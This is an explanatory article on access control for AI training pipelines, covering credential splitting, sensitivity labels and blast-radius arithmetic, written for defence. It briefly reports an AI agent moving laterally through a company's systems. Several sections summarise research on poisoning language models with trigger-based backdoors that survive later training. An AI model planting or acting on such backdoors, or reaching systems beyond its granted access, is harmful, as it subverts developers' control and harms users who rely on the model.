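# Access control and credential segmentation for AI training data pipelines

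## What a training pipeline contains and who can open it

A training pipeline is a chain of programs that produces a large language model by collecting text, cleaning it, training a neural network on it and testing the result. Access control determines which people and programs may read, change or delete what the pipeline stores. The pipeline stores two kinds of things worth stealing, the data and the weights. Some of the data may be licensed or private. The weights are the numbers the network has learned, so anyone who copies them has the model.

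Programs do most of the daily work in a training pipeline, and they log in to storage much as people do. In a new pipeline, all the programs often share one login. Credential segmentation means replacing that login with several, each limited to part of the pipeline, so that one stolen login does not give access to everything. These limits are needed long before a model reaches customers. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists identity, authentication and access control among the safeguards for all four phases of a system's life, from design to operation.

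### One batch of documents, from crawler to release

Most developers keep their pipelines private, but the Allen Institute for AI published nearly all of one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes it in enough detail to follow a single batch, a collection of academic PDFs, through it.

A crawler called AI2Bot fetched 238 million documents from academic sites and paper repositories. Simple filters removed spam and most non-English documents, and a program called olmOCR converted the rest to plain text, which left 160 million documents. A deduplication job removed near-copies. Then two sizes of Gemma 3, a Google language model, searched the remaining documents for personal information, such as government ID numbers, login details, or medical facts tied to a named person. That step removed 4.9% of the documents, and cruder rules, such as those against too many tables or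 digits, left 108 million.

The personal-data filter matters for access as well as privacy, because the raw store may hold bank statements and passwords, while the filtered store should hold very few. A training job that can open the raw store can therefore read data that nobody intends to train on.

Cleaning also includes decontamination, the removal of documents that contain test questions. For *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a language model built to run on users' own devices, the cleaning job dropped all 2.3 million documents that shared thirteen consecutive words or word pieces with a test item. To do this, the job needed read access to the evaluation sets, which a cautious developer would rather keep away from any process that handles training data.

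Next came labelling, in which a classifier sorted the Olmo PDFs into 24 topics. Classifiers learn from examples, which another model may supply. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a Portuguese-language project, used the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to judge the quality of 700,000 documents. Later in the pipeline, labels take the form of preference pairs. The Olmo team had a strong model and a much weaker one answer the same prompt, and marked the stronger model's answer as preferred.

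Mixing sets how much of each source goes into the new model's training data. The team trained many tiny models on different proportions, used the results to predict how any other mix would perform, and searched for the best one. The PDFs made up 13.6% of the final mix of 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The program OLMo-core then trained the network on up to 1,024 graphics processors and saved checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. Another program, Open Instruct, ran the later reinforcement learning, and a third, OLMES, scored the results. The institute publicly released the weights, data and intermediate checkpoints. A commercial developer would more likely copy the chosen checkpoint into a model registry, the catalogue from which its production systems load models.

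Each stage needs permission to read from some places and to write to others.

| Stage | Program | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | AI2Bot | Public websites | Raw PDFs |
| Parsing and cleaning | olmOCR, deduplication and filter jobs | Raw PDFs, evaluation sets | Clean text |
| Labelling | Topic and quality classifiers, judge models | Clean text | Labels, preference pairs |
| Mixing | Mixing jobs with small trial models | All labelled sources, evaluation sets | Proportions, final mix |
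| Training | OLMo-core, Open Instruct | Final mix, preference pairs, earlier checkpoints | New checkpoints |
| Evaluation | OLMES | Checkpoints, evaluation sets | Scores |
| Release | A publishing job | Chosen checkpoint, its scores | Public copy or model registry |

The evaluation sets and checkpoints each appear in three rows, so the data can't be divided to give every program its own store. Handoffs between teams also complicate access. According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), different teams typically handle initial training, fine-tuning and deployment, and the model is stored between these stages, when misconfigured permissions could let an insider change the weights.

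### How a program gets in

The olmOCR job that opens the raw PDFs is a principal, meaning any person, program or agent that a system can identify and grant permissions to. The engineer who started the job is another. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, calls the principal the unit of accountability. That is a good reason to give the job a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, instead of letting it use the engineer's own account. If documents are deleted, the log then shows which program did it.

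The job uses its account by presenting a credential, the secret or token that proves a principal's identity. Authentication uses that proof to check whether the request comes from the olmOCR job. Authorisation then determines what the job may do, in this case read raw PDFs and write plain text. A thief with a stolen credential passes authentication, but authorisation still limits the damage they can do.

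Credentials differ in how long they stay useful to a thief. A static key stays valid until someone changes or revokes it, so a key that an engineer pasted into the crawler's settings two years ago may still open the raw store today. A short-lived token expires by itself, usually within minutes or hours; a one-hour token is enough for a forty-minute evaluation job. The service that issues tokens signs them with a key, and whoever holds that key can create a valid token for any job. Some static credentials are hard to avoid, such as the password to a licensed news archive, but a secrets store can hold that password and give it to the crawler when a crawl begins. Workload identity removes the need for a stored key. The platform checks what a running job is, such as the approved training program on the training cluster, and then gives it an identity.

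Permissions also differ in how long they last. The crawler has standing access if its account can write to the raw store all year, even in months when no crawl is running. A task-scoped permission ends with its task, so a labelling run can read its 700,000 documents only until it finishes. The difference matters most for an agent, an AI model that uses tools and credentials and chooses its own steps towards a goal. The olmOCR job does much the same thing every time, but an agent told to find out why last week's scores fell might open logs, datasets or checkpoints, and nobody can list in advance which. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that has to post a comment on one issue in a software tracker. The agent needs write access to one comment box, and nobody could have known that before someone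 stated the task.

A sensitivity label indicates how much harm would result from disclosing or altering a dataset or system. The unfiltered PDFs would carry a stricter label than a copy of Wikipedia. A credential's reach, which security teams often call its blast radius, is everything a thief could read, change or delete by starting with that credential, including through other credentials found along the way. For example, if the labelling job's settings file contains a key to the checkpoint store, the labelling account's reach includes the checkpoints, even though nobody granted the account access to them.

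Granting permissions to principals one at a time quickly becomes tedious, so administrators commonly use role-based access control. They define roles, which are named sets of permissions, and assign principals to them. For example, a "corpus reader" role might allow the mixing jobs and two data engineers to read clean text and labels. When a new source arrives, the administrator adds it to the role once. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends roles with fine-grained permissions for the systems that serve finished models. Roles tend to accumulate permissions because people add them to solve immediate problems and hesitate to remove them in case a forgotten job breaks. Every holder of a role gets all of its permissions.

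### Four kinds of harm

Someone who steals a pipeline credential may be able to copy, alter or delete whatever the account can open, and to move on to other systems. The first three are similar to the categories of unauthorised release, modification and denial of use in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper.

Copying a model takes the least permission. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* reports on attacks that an IBM team carried out against clients' training systems at the clients' request. Read-only access was enough to download a complete model from Amazon's SageMaker platform, whereas replacing a stored model with a tampered one required write access. A company that sells access to its model may lose its product if the model is copied, while an open project such as Olmo loses little.

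If a thief deleted a model's checkpoints, training would have to restart from the last surviving copy, and repeating the lost work would take time and computing. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days.

Training systems are vulnerable to lateral movement, which means using access to one system to gain access to another. Hawkins calls their components highly privileged because the machines that run training code frequently hold credentials for other training systems or for company-wide data stores. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, traces how an AI agent moved this way through the company's systems in July 2026.

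Alteration may go unnoticed for longer than deletion or copying. A thief can change documents, labels, the mixing proportions (so that a bad source counts for more), or a checkpoint from which training will resume. Staff will notice a deletion when the next job fails. Unusual network traffic may reveal a large copy, although a patient thief can keep the traffic low. An altered document is one among a hundred million, in a store that legitimate jobs keep rewriting, and it has no effect until a model has trained on it. Even then the effect may stay hidden, because poisoned data can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input, and ordinary tests may never include that input.

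Training again on the declared data and comparing the weights does not normally show whether a developer used only that data, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B*. Computers round after every addition, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in their last digits, and different chips add long sums in different orders. Two honest runs on different hardware therefore end with slightly different weights, so a mismatch proves nothing, yet a backdoor may need only a few data points. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues trained a model of 1.6 billion parameters with the order of every operation fixed, so that outsiders can replay any single training step on ordinary hardware and compare the result bit for bit. The replay would expose data that someone added to the training run but left out of the declared dataset, but not a document that a thief had altered before the developer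 declared the dataset, because every step would still match.

### One account for everything, and two rules against it

Teams start with one broad account because it takes minutes to set up and research changes faster than permissions do. Ettinger and colleagues tried 25 sources of mathematical data in 80 small training runs and kept five. Their sources were changing throughout development, the PDFs were ready well after the rest, and the mix for the second phase of training drew on 24 sources at once. If each source had needed its own permission, somebody would have had to grant access for test after test, and a run that halted overnight on a refused request would have left expensive processors idle.

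Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated this problem in one of their eight design principles, psychological acceptability, which requires protection to be easy enough for people to apply routinely and correctly. But an account with broad access directly conflicts with two of their other principles.

Least privilege is the rule that a principal gets only the permissions its work requires. It limits the damage an accident or a theft can do, and it leaves investigators fewer programs to examine afterwards, because fewer could have misused any given permission. In the Olmo pipeline, it would remove the parser's access to the checkpoints and the training job's access to the raw PDFs.

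The other principle in the paper is separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people or programs can hold the keys, and then no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Bank deposit boxes work this way. Separation of duties applies the same idea to a whole process, so that no principal can complete a sensitive process alone. A familiar example is two-person code review, which the Coalition for Secure AI recommends to protect a model's source code from tampering.

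An account can satisfy least privilege and still violate separation of duties. For example, a promotion job might test a finished checkpoint, record the score and, if the score is high enough, copy the checkpoint into the model registry. Production systems load a model only if a passing score exists for that exact file. The job's account can read checkpoints and evaluation sets, write scores, and write to the registry. The job needs all of these permissions, so the account satisfies least privilege. But anyone who steals its credential can put a tampered model in the registry and write the passing score that lets it into production.

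The fix is to split the job in two and give each part its own account. The evaluation account writes scores and has no access to the registry, while the release account writes to the registry and can read scores but not change them. A thief with only the evaluation credential could still get a poor checkpoint from training released by writing false scores, but would need both credentials to substitute a model from outside. The team has to maintain a second account and a hand-over that can fail, and the split adds no protection if both credentials sit in a secrets store that either job can read in full.

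## Ranking datasets and systems by sensitivity

Before an administrator can divide one broad account into several, someone has to decide what each part of the pipeline needs protection from. Each dataset and system gets two sensitivity labels, one for the harm disclosure would do and one for the harm alteration would do. A single scale from public to secret would cover only disclosure. The web pages in a training set may be public, for example, but an attacker who can alter the developer's copy can change what the model learns.

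### Assets, owners and labels

Ranking starts with a list of assets. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) names seven components: training data, testing data, models, model architectures, weights, and two kinds of software that connect a model to other programs. This list is a reasonable start but has no separate entries for training code, logs or checkpoints, and people who write inventories from memory also forget backups and old experiments. An engineer can catch most of these by going through the storage itself and noting which jobs read from and write to each location.

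Each asset then needs an owner, one named person who sets its labels and settles disputes about them. The best choice is usually someone who understands the harm a leak would cause, rather than the server administrator. For a licensed news archive, that is the person who negotiated the contract.

Three levels each for disclosure and alteration are enough to begin with. A disclosure label of 1 means outsiders already have the material or could have it, 2 means a leak would cost money or break a contract, and 3 means a leak would seriously harm people or give away something the developer can't get back. An alteration label of 1 means a later step would probably catch or repair a bad change, 2 means the change could spoil one piece of work, and 3 means it could reach a released model unnoticed or influence the decision to release one. Deletion has no separate label because backups undo most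 of the harm and the right to delete can follow the alteration label. A system such as the training cluster takes the highest disclosure label and the highest alteration label of anything it stores or can change.

A company that sells access to its model might label its assets like this:

| Asset | Owner | Disclosure | Alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text, raw | Head of data collection | 2 | 1 |
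| Public web text, cleaned | Head of data collection | 1 | 3 |
| Licensed corpora | Licensing manager | 2 | 3 |
| User conversations | Privacy lead | 3 | 2 |
| Preference labels | Head of post-training | 2 | 3 |
| Private evaluation answer keys | Evaluation lead | 3 | 3 |
| Training code | Head of training engineering | 3 | 3 |
| Checkpoints | Leader of the training run | 3 | 3 |
| Final weights | Release manager | 3 | 3 |

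Web text appears twice because cleaning changes both its disclosure label and its alteration label. The raw store has the higher disclosure label because it still holds what the personal-data filter will remove, including any working passwords, which need separate handling. Its alteration label is low because strangers wrote all of the text and anything an attacker adds must still pass the filters. The cleaned store has a higher alteration label because documents added there skip the filters.

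Licensed text enters the model the same way, and leaking it would also breach the contract. The supplier's copy may already have been tampered with, so RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, part of its lifecycle guide, includes rigorous vetting of data vendors for poisoning.

User conversations get a 3 for disclosure because people confide in chatbots. They get a lower label for alteration because the store already contains whatever users typed, so nobody should train on it without reviewing it first. If staff select some conversations for fine-tuning, the selected copy needs a 3 for alteration.

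Preference labels reveal how the developer wants its model to behave, but tampering is a greater danger than disclosure. An attacker can mark the worse answer as preferred without changing the text of either answer, so a text filter won't detect the change. Some of the attacks in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) worked this way, flipping the preference whenever a chosen phrase appeared in the prompt. Fine-tuning data is just as vulnerable. In the same experiments, poisoning 90 of the 4,500 examples (2%) that taught a model to refuse harmful requests made the attack succeed more than 90% of the time when the phrase was present and almost never when it was absent.

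A leaked answer key may end up in training data. The test then measures memorization, and the only fix is to write a new one. An attacker who can alter the key can choose which checkpoint looks good. The key to a public benchmark would score 1 for disclosure but still score 3 for alteration.

Training code contains the developer's methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so stolen methods could save a rival years. The code also runs with the training job's permissions, so anyone who can change the code can use those permissions.

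A late checkpoint is nearly as valuable as the final weights, and training may resume from it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned checkpoints can let an attacker run commands through a coding agent. Checkpoints of tiny trial models can have lower sensitivity labels. Final weights need protection from both theft and tampering, because an attacker who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions, and one who alters them affects every customer.

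Four of the nine rows have a 3 in both columns, so the labels can't rank those assets against one another. A developer that needs finer distinctions can assign numerical weights when it decides how many accounts to create.

### Two models that disagree about writing

The two labels originated separately in research for the US military. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) began a mathematical treatment of secrecy. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (Biba, 1977) did the same for integrity, meaning protection from improper change. Both models give a level to each principal as well as to each dataset. D stands for a disclosure level, A for an alteration level, p for a principal and x for a dataset.

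The Bell-LaPadula model, which Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, restates in modern notation, has two main rules:

- p may read x only if D(p) ≥ D(x).
- p may write to x only if D(x) ≥ D(p).

The read rule is what most people expect of a security clearance. The write rule, known as the star property, stops a program that has read secrets from copying them into a less protected file. The write rule applies even to a program that nobody suspects, because it may contain hidden malicious code.

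The strict form of Biba's model turns both rules round:

- p may read x only if A(x) ≥ A(p).
- p may write to x only if A(p) ≥ A(x).

Here the write rule stops a low-trust program from changing important data directly. The read rule prevents it from doing so indirectly, by feeding bad data to a trusted program that then passes it on.

Bell-LaPadula and Biba conflict over who may write to the cleaned web text, which has D = 1 and A = 3. Suppose the crawler runs at level 1 on both scales, and the job that releases finished models runs at level 3 on both. Bell-LaPadula lets the crawler write to the text, since the crawler holds no secrets, but refuses the release job, which might copy weights into a public file. Biba refuses the crawler, because it handles content from unknown sources, and permits the release job. Bell-LaPadula lets both programs read the text, but Biba would stop the release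 job from reading anything with an alteration label below 3.

Using one label for both D and A would make matters worse. The two read rules together would require the principal's level to be both at least and at most the dataset's level, so every program could read and write only at exactly its own level. MITRE gives the example of a database of interstate roads, which many ordinary programs consult but which military logistics would depend on in an emergency. A single level can't express that the database has to be both "observable by everyone" and "modifiable by no one".

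Even with two labels, a pipeline can't satisfy both models everywhere. The cleaning job reads raw text at D = 2 and A = 1, and writes cleaned text at D = 1 and A = 3. This breaks both models' write rules, because the job moves material into a store that is less secret and more trusted. Bell and LaPadula allowed for "trusted subjects", which are exempt from the star property because somebody has judged that they put information only where it belongs. The cleaning job needs a similar exemption from each model, so its code and credential deserve as much protection as anything in the pipeline.

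An administrator can check a list of permissions against the rules. An account is an exception if it reads at a higher disclosure level or a lower alteration level than it writes at. A named person should have approved each exception.

### Why public text needs write protection

Researchers used to think about poisoning as a share of the training data, with 0.1% as a typical figure. On that view, large models were fairly safe, because an attacker would have to plant many more documents to reach the same share of a larger dataset.

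Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this view in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

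The attack was designed to make models produce gibberish when they saw a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 clean passages with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of its continuations, which is higher when text is less predictable. The text was already visibly damaged when perplexity rose by 50.

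The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. Larger models were trained on far more clean text, but this didn't weaken the effect. For the largest model, the 250 documents were about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data. An attacker who needed 0.1% would have had to plant about 600 times as much.

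The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage of the dataset in fine-tuning, where the implanted behaviour was to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

These results don't show that 250 documents would compromise a commercial model. Anthropic describes the gibberish behaviour as low-stakes and leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The largest dataset in the study had 260 billion tokens, while the Olmo 3 mix had more than twenty times as many. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They found that further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

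In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor planted in pretraining data persisted through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The attack poisoned 0.1% of the data, so the result doesn't show that a backdoor planted with a few hundred documents would also persist. Standard benchmarks didn't reveal the poisoning in the 4-billion-parameter model, which averaged 58.5% after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean version.

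A thief with write access to the cleaned store can add documents after the filters have run. Sherman argues that access controls are the wrong tool against poisoning and that developers need to filter their data instead. This is true for web pages that an attacker poisons before the crawler arrives, since no permission inside the company affects them, but not for the cleaned store. Anthropic notes that the main obstacle for attackers was getting material they control into the training set at all, not the number of documents, and a stolen write credential removes that obstacle.

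Inspection is a poor substitute for write protection. If someone planted 250 documents among the 108 million filtered PDFs in the Olmo pipeline, they would make up one document in 432,000. A reviewer who read n documents at random would miss all the planted ones with a probability of about e^(−n/432,000). The reviewer would therefore have to read about 1.3 million documents for a 95% chance of encountering even one, and would then have to recognise it.

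### Labels for derived data

Jobs create new datasets constantly, and owners can't label each one by hand. A workable default is to give each new dataset the highest disclosure label and the lowest alteration label among its inputs. A merged file reveals everything its parts reveal, so it needs the highest disclosure label. It gets the lowest alteration label because that label also records how carefully people have guarded the data so far, and merging can't make a loosely guarded source trustworthy.

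Suppose a mixing job combines cleaned web text (rated 1 for disclosure and 3 for alteration), a licensed corpus (2, 3) and raw user conversations (3, 2). The resulting dataset is rated (3, 2), so it is as private as the conversations and not trustworthy enough to train a model whose checkpoints are rated 3 for alteration. Somebody has to vet the conversations first or leave them out. Biba proved the general rule for one of the policies in MITRE's report: the integrity level at the end of any chain of reads and writes can't exceed the level at the start.

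Automatic inheritance makes labels drift to the extremes. If a secret report and a public dictionary are open together and the system relabels both, the dictionary becomes secret. Biba saw integrity levels drift down instead. Under his low-water-mark policy, a program's level drops whenever it reads something less trusted, and it can regain its former level only by restarting. An evaluation job that opened one raw web page could no longer record its scores. It is better to refuse the read or to give the job that needs raw pages a separate account.

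Some derived data, such as embeddings, is less obviously sensitive than a merged file. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and a deduplication job may use them to find near-copies. Similar documents get similar numbers, so a thief who suspects that a certain letter is in the collection can embed a guess at its text and look for a match. Embeddings should therefore keep the disclosure label of their source text.

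Logs record whatever jobs print, including fragments of documents, so their disclosure label should match the most private data those jobs can read. They also need a 3 for alteration, regardless of the default rule, because investigators will rely on them after a theft. RAND recommends backups that nobody can change, especially for log data.

Weights may contain memorised parts of their training data. RAND's list of threats includes model inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model, and membership inference, which works out whether a particular record was in the training set. A model trained on user conversations therefore starts with a 3 for disclosure, even if the company planned to publish the model. Weights also inherit some of the secrecy of the training methods because access to the weights can reveal those methods, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out.

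A checkpoint inherits the alteration label of the one it was trained from, and the evidence is mixed on whether clean training can restore that label. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, training on clean preference pairs switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) reports a case where clean training strengthened the backdoor. Poisoned fine-tuning data had taught models to consult a tool that the attacker controlled, though they did so at most 0.2% of the time after fine-tuning. Because the tool gave correct answers, which reinforcement learning rewards, an unmodified reinforcement learning run raised the rate to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training. Whether later training removes a backdoor seems to depend on whether the hidden behaviour earns reward, which the developer can't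 know in advance. A suspect checkpoint should therefore keep its low label, and so should every model trained from it.

### Changing a label

A disclosure label can be lowered when the contents or the circumstances change. If a filter removes personal details, the filtered copy gets a lower label and the original keeps its own. A label can also be lowered because the company has retired a test or published a model. Once a model's weights are public, the remaining copies no longer need to be kept secret, but the copy that customers load still needs a 3 for alteration. A label shouldn't be lowered just because it slows people down, though the delay may be a reason to make a filtered copy.

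Even if a reviewer reads 3,000 randomly chosen documents from a filtered dataset and finds no personal details, as many as one in a thousand documents in the dataset could still contain them, at 95% confidence. In a collection of 108 million, that would be 108,000 documents. The dataset's owner has to decide whether that is tolerable, and the answer may differ for academic papers and medical chats.

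In Biba's scheme, people outside the system decide how important a piece of information is, and the system only enforces their decision. In Multics, the operating system he wrote for, only a privileged user could change a label once it was set, short of deleting the file or wiping the storage volume, according to *Multics Design Document MDD-002*. In a training pipeline, the owner can propose a lower disclosure label and someone from another team, such as privacy or security, can approve it. Raising an alteration label needs the same two people, because it also lets data flow where the rules would otherwise block it. Anyone should be able to tighten a label at once, since doing so by mistake only causes delay.

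### What RAND asks for and what it leaves open

Labels rank harm, but they don't specify how much protection each rank requires. RAND has published three frameworks that help with this. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. Level 1 should withstand amateurs, level 3 criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, and level 5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the five levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. The lifecycle guide lists controls but doesn't define security levels.

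The weights report begins with access controls, logs and least privilege at level 1. By level 3 it adds approval by more than one person for sensitive operations, and software interfaces that make the weights hard to copy. Insights are harder to confine than weights because they exist in code, documents and people's heads, so the 2026 extension relies on compartmentalisation, which limits how many people and machines hold the whole picture. The extension introduces formal data classification at level 3, so a developer aiming for that level needs some form of labels.

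Only the lifecycle guide directly addresses access to training data. It recommends clearance levels, least privilege, and role-based limits on who may start or change a training run. For weights, RAND also recommends encryption and role-based access, citing the harm from theft and alteration. The 2024 report, by contrast, explicitly excludes training data secrecy and model integrity from its scope.

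All three sources leave the main choices to the developer. RAND offers its weight levels as benchmarks to adapt. Some of the experts it consulted wanted the number of people with access to weights cut to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework descriptive, and accept that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. The lifecycle guide restricts access to "sensitive" data without defining the word. A developer that took it to mean "secret" could apply all those restrictions and still let any account in the company rewrite its web text.

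## Deciding how many accounts to create and what each may do

To divide one broad account into several, an administrator needs to know how likely a thief is to get each credential and what the thief could reach with it, as well as the data's sensitivity labels. A credential's list of permissions doesn't show everything a thief could reach, because some permissions give access to other accounts.

### Reach as a graph

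Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "domain" for the objects a principal can currently access directly. An account's reach also includes assets accessible through other accounts, and a directed graph can show both. The graph has a node for every account and asset. An arrow, called an edge, runs from an account to each asset it may read, change or delete, and to each account it could take over. An account's reach is every asset a thief can get to by following the arrows from it.

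*CloudLens* (2024), a system for finding weaknesses in cloud permissions, builds its graph from three kinds of fact: who has permissions over a data store, who has permissions over another account, and who may add new permissions. Permissions over data stores are easy to list. Power over another account is easier to miss, because it takes several forms:

- Reading the account's credential. In one attack that Hawkins describes, the password to a model-tracking server was sitting in plain text in a data scientist's notebook.
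- Acting as the account. Cloud platforms let an administrator allow one account to request tokens for another, which they call impersonation.
- Running code where the account is logged in. On Google Cloud, any process on a virtual machine can by default get a token for the machine's service account.
- Changing the account's permissions, or the list of principals that may use it.

A single permission can indirectly grant many others. Kubernetes is software that schedules programs across a cluster of machines, which administrators can divide into namespaces. According to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, anyone who may start a program in a namespace can use every service account in it and read the secrets stored there. A researcher with permission to launch jobs may therefore have the training account's permissions without appearing on any list of people who can read training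 data.

Edges can also form chains. Google Cloud warns that an account in one project may be able to impersonate an account in a second project, which can impersonate one in a third. *The epidemiology of lateral movement* (2019) modelled theft as an infection spreading along such chains, and searched for "gatekeepers", the systems a thief must pass through to reach a particular asset. Removing an edge at a gatekeeper protects the asset from every account behind that gatekeeper, so it usually achieves more than reducing permissions one account at a time.

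The right to grant permissions needs cautious treatment. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) points out that an agent may be unable to open sensitive data but still have the authority to approve someone else's access to it. Parisel also cites a result by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman that unless a system restricts how permissions can change, it is hard in general to decide whether a principal could ever acquire a given right. An administrator can avoid this problem by overestimating what each account can reach. If an account could grant itself access to a dataset, the graph should include an edge from the account to that dataset, even if no one has used that power. The overestimate is useful only if few accounts can grant permissions.

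No single screen shows the whole graph. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), which evaluates automated cloud investigations, describes exposure as a property of a chain of network connections, identities and data locations. Two of its test questions are a good place to start: which secrets can more than one identity read, and which secrets would a compromised program expose? Scanning tools help, but a clean scan doesn't prove that an account's reach is small. *TAC* (2023) sorts the ways of gaining permissions into five categories and reports coverage gaps in all the existing detectors it examined.

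The edges should come from the permissions an account holds, not from what its designers think it uses. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) compared the two in 789 serverless applications, small programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. It found that 47.7% had unneeded permissions and 18.8% had ones that could help an intruder gain more. The main cause was the wildcard, a rule that grants every action or every resource of some type. Training pipelines may have more or fewer unneeded permissions, but wildcards are just as convenient there.

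### Expected loss

Once the graph exists, an administrator can score a design. Give each asset a value, and let V(a) be the total value of everything account a reaches. Let p(a) be the probability that a thief steals that account's credential directly within a year. The expected yearly loss L is the sum over all accounts:

L = Σ p(a) × V(a)

The word "directly" prevents double counting. If an attacker can get from the parser's account to the training account, V(parser) already includes what the training account can reach, so p(training) should exclude thefts that start with the parser's account.

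*Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (Taipale and Lainio, 2026) uses the same kind of sum and shows that it never understates the expected loss but can overstate it. If someone steals two credentials that both reach the weights, the sum includes the weights' value twice, though the developer can lose their secrecy only once. The exact expected loss is each asset's value multiplied by the probability that someone steals at least one credential that reaches it, added up across all assets. The paper's sum is close to this figure when thefts are rare, and it is easier to work out by hand.

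The probabilities are guesses. Taipale and Lainio take them as inputs and don't try to estimate them, so the formula is better for comparing two designs under the same guesses than for predicting next year's losses.

It also shows that splitting an account doesn't automatically help. Suppose one account reaches assets worth V and has a probability p of theft, so its expected loss is pV. Replace it with n accounts, each reaching a separate 1/n of the value, and suppose each is as likely to be stolen as the original. The new expected loss is

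n × p × (V/n) = pV

which is exactly what it was before. The thefts don't have to be independent, because expected values add up either way. What falls is the loss per theft, from V to V/n. If ten accounts each have an independent 1% chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft in a year rises from 1% to about 9.6%, but each theft exposes only a tenth of the value. A developer may well prefer that, since a company can survive a small loss more easily than a total one. On average, though, it loses as much as before.

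The result holds only if every account is equally exposed, which isn't true in a pipeline. A parser opens millions of files written by strangers, any of which might exploit a bug in it, while an export job handles a few files that the developer made. Expected loss falls when the exposed programs can't reach the valuable assets. Taipale and Lainio also conclude from their formula that "high-probability principals should control little descendant weight", meaning that the accounts most likely to be compromised should give an attacker access to little of value.

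Splitting permissions between accounts also reduces risk when harm requires two permissions together, as with the promotion job that could both record a passing score and release a model. If one account holds both permissions and has a 1% chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief can release a tampered model is 1%. If the permissions are split between two accounts, each with an independent 1% chance of being stolen, it falls to 0.01%. If both credentials sit in a secrets store that has a 0.5% chance of leaking everything, the thefts are no longer independent, and the split only cuts the risk roughly in half. L adds up accounts one at a time, so it leaves out harms that require two accounts, and the administrator has to list those separately.

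### A worked example with six programs

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has six assets, each valued by the harm that copying it would cause: web crawl 1, licensed text 3, user conversations 8, preference labels 5, answer keys 6 and model weights 10, for a total of 33. Six programs work on these assets. Each year, the parser has a 10% chance of being compromised and the other five programs have a 1% chance each, with each compromise independent of the others.

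If the six programs share one account, a thief who breaks into any of them gets everything. The chance that all six stay safe is 0.9 × 0.99⁵, or about 85.6%, so the chance of theft is 14.4%. The expected loss is 14.4% of 33, or about 4.76 a year.

Now give each program its own account.

| Account | Reaches | Value reached | Chance of theft | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Crawl | 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
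| Parser | Crawl | 1 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Labelling | Conversations, labels | 13 | 1% | 0.13 |
| Training | Everything except answer keys | 27 | 1% | 0.27 |
| Evaluation | Answer keys, weights | 16 | 1% | 0.16 |
| Export | Weights | 10 | 1% | 0.10 |
| Total | | | | 0.77 |

The expected loss falls by 84%, to about 0.77 (0.76 if each asset is counted only once). Most of the improvement comes from the parser, which used to put 33 at risk with a 10% chance of theft and now puts 1 at risk. This is consistent with the equal-split result because the shared credential could be stolen through any of the six programs, while each new credential can be stolen only through the one program that uses it.

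Next, suppose someone leaves the training credential in a folder that the parser can read. The parser's reach rises from 1 to 27, and the total rises back to about 3.37, undoing roughly two-thirds of the improvement. The parser's own permissions on the six assets are unchanged, so a review that checked only those would find nothing wrong.

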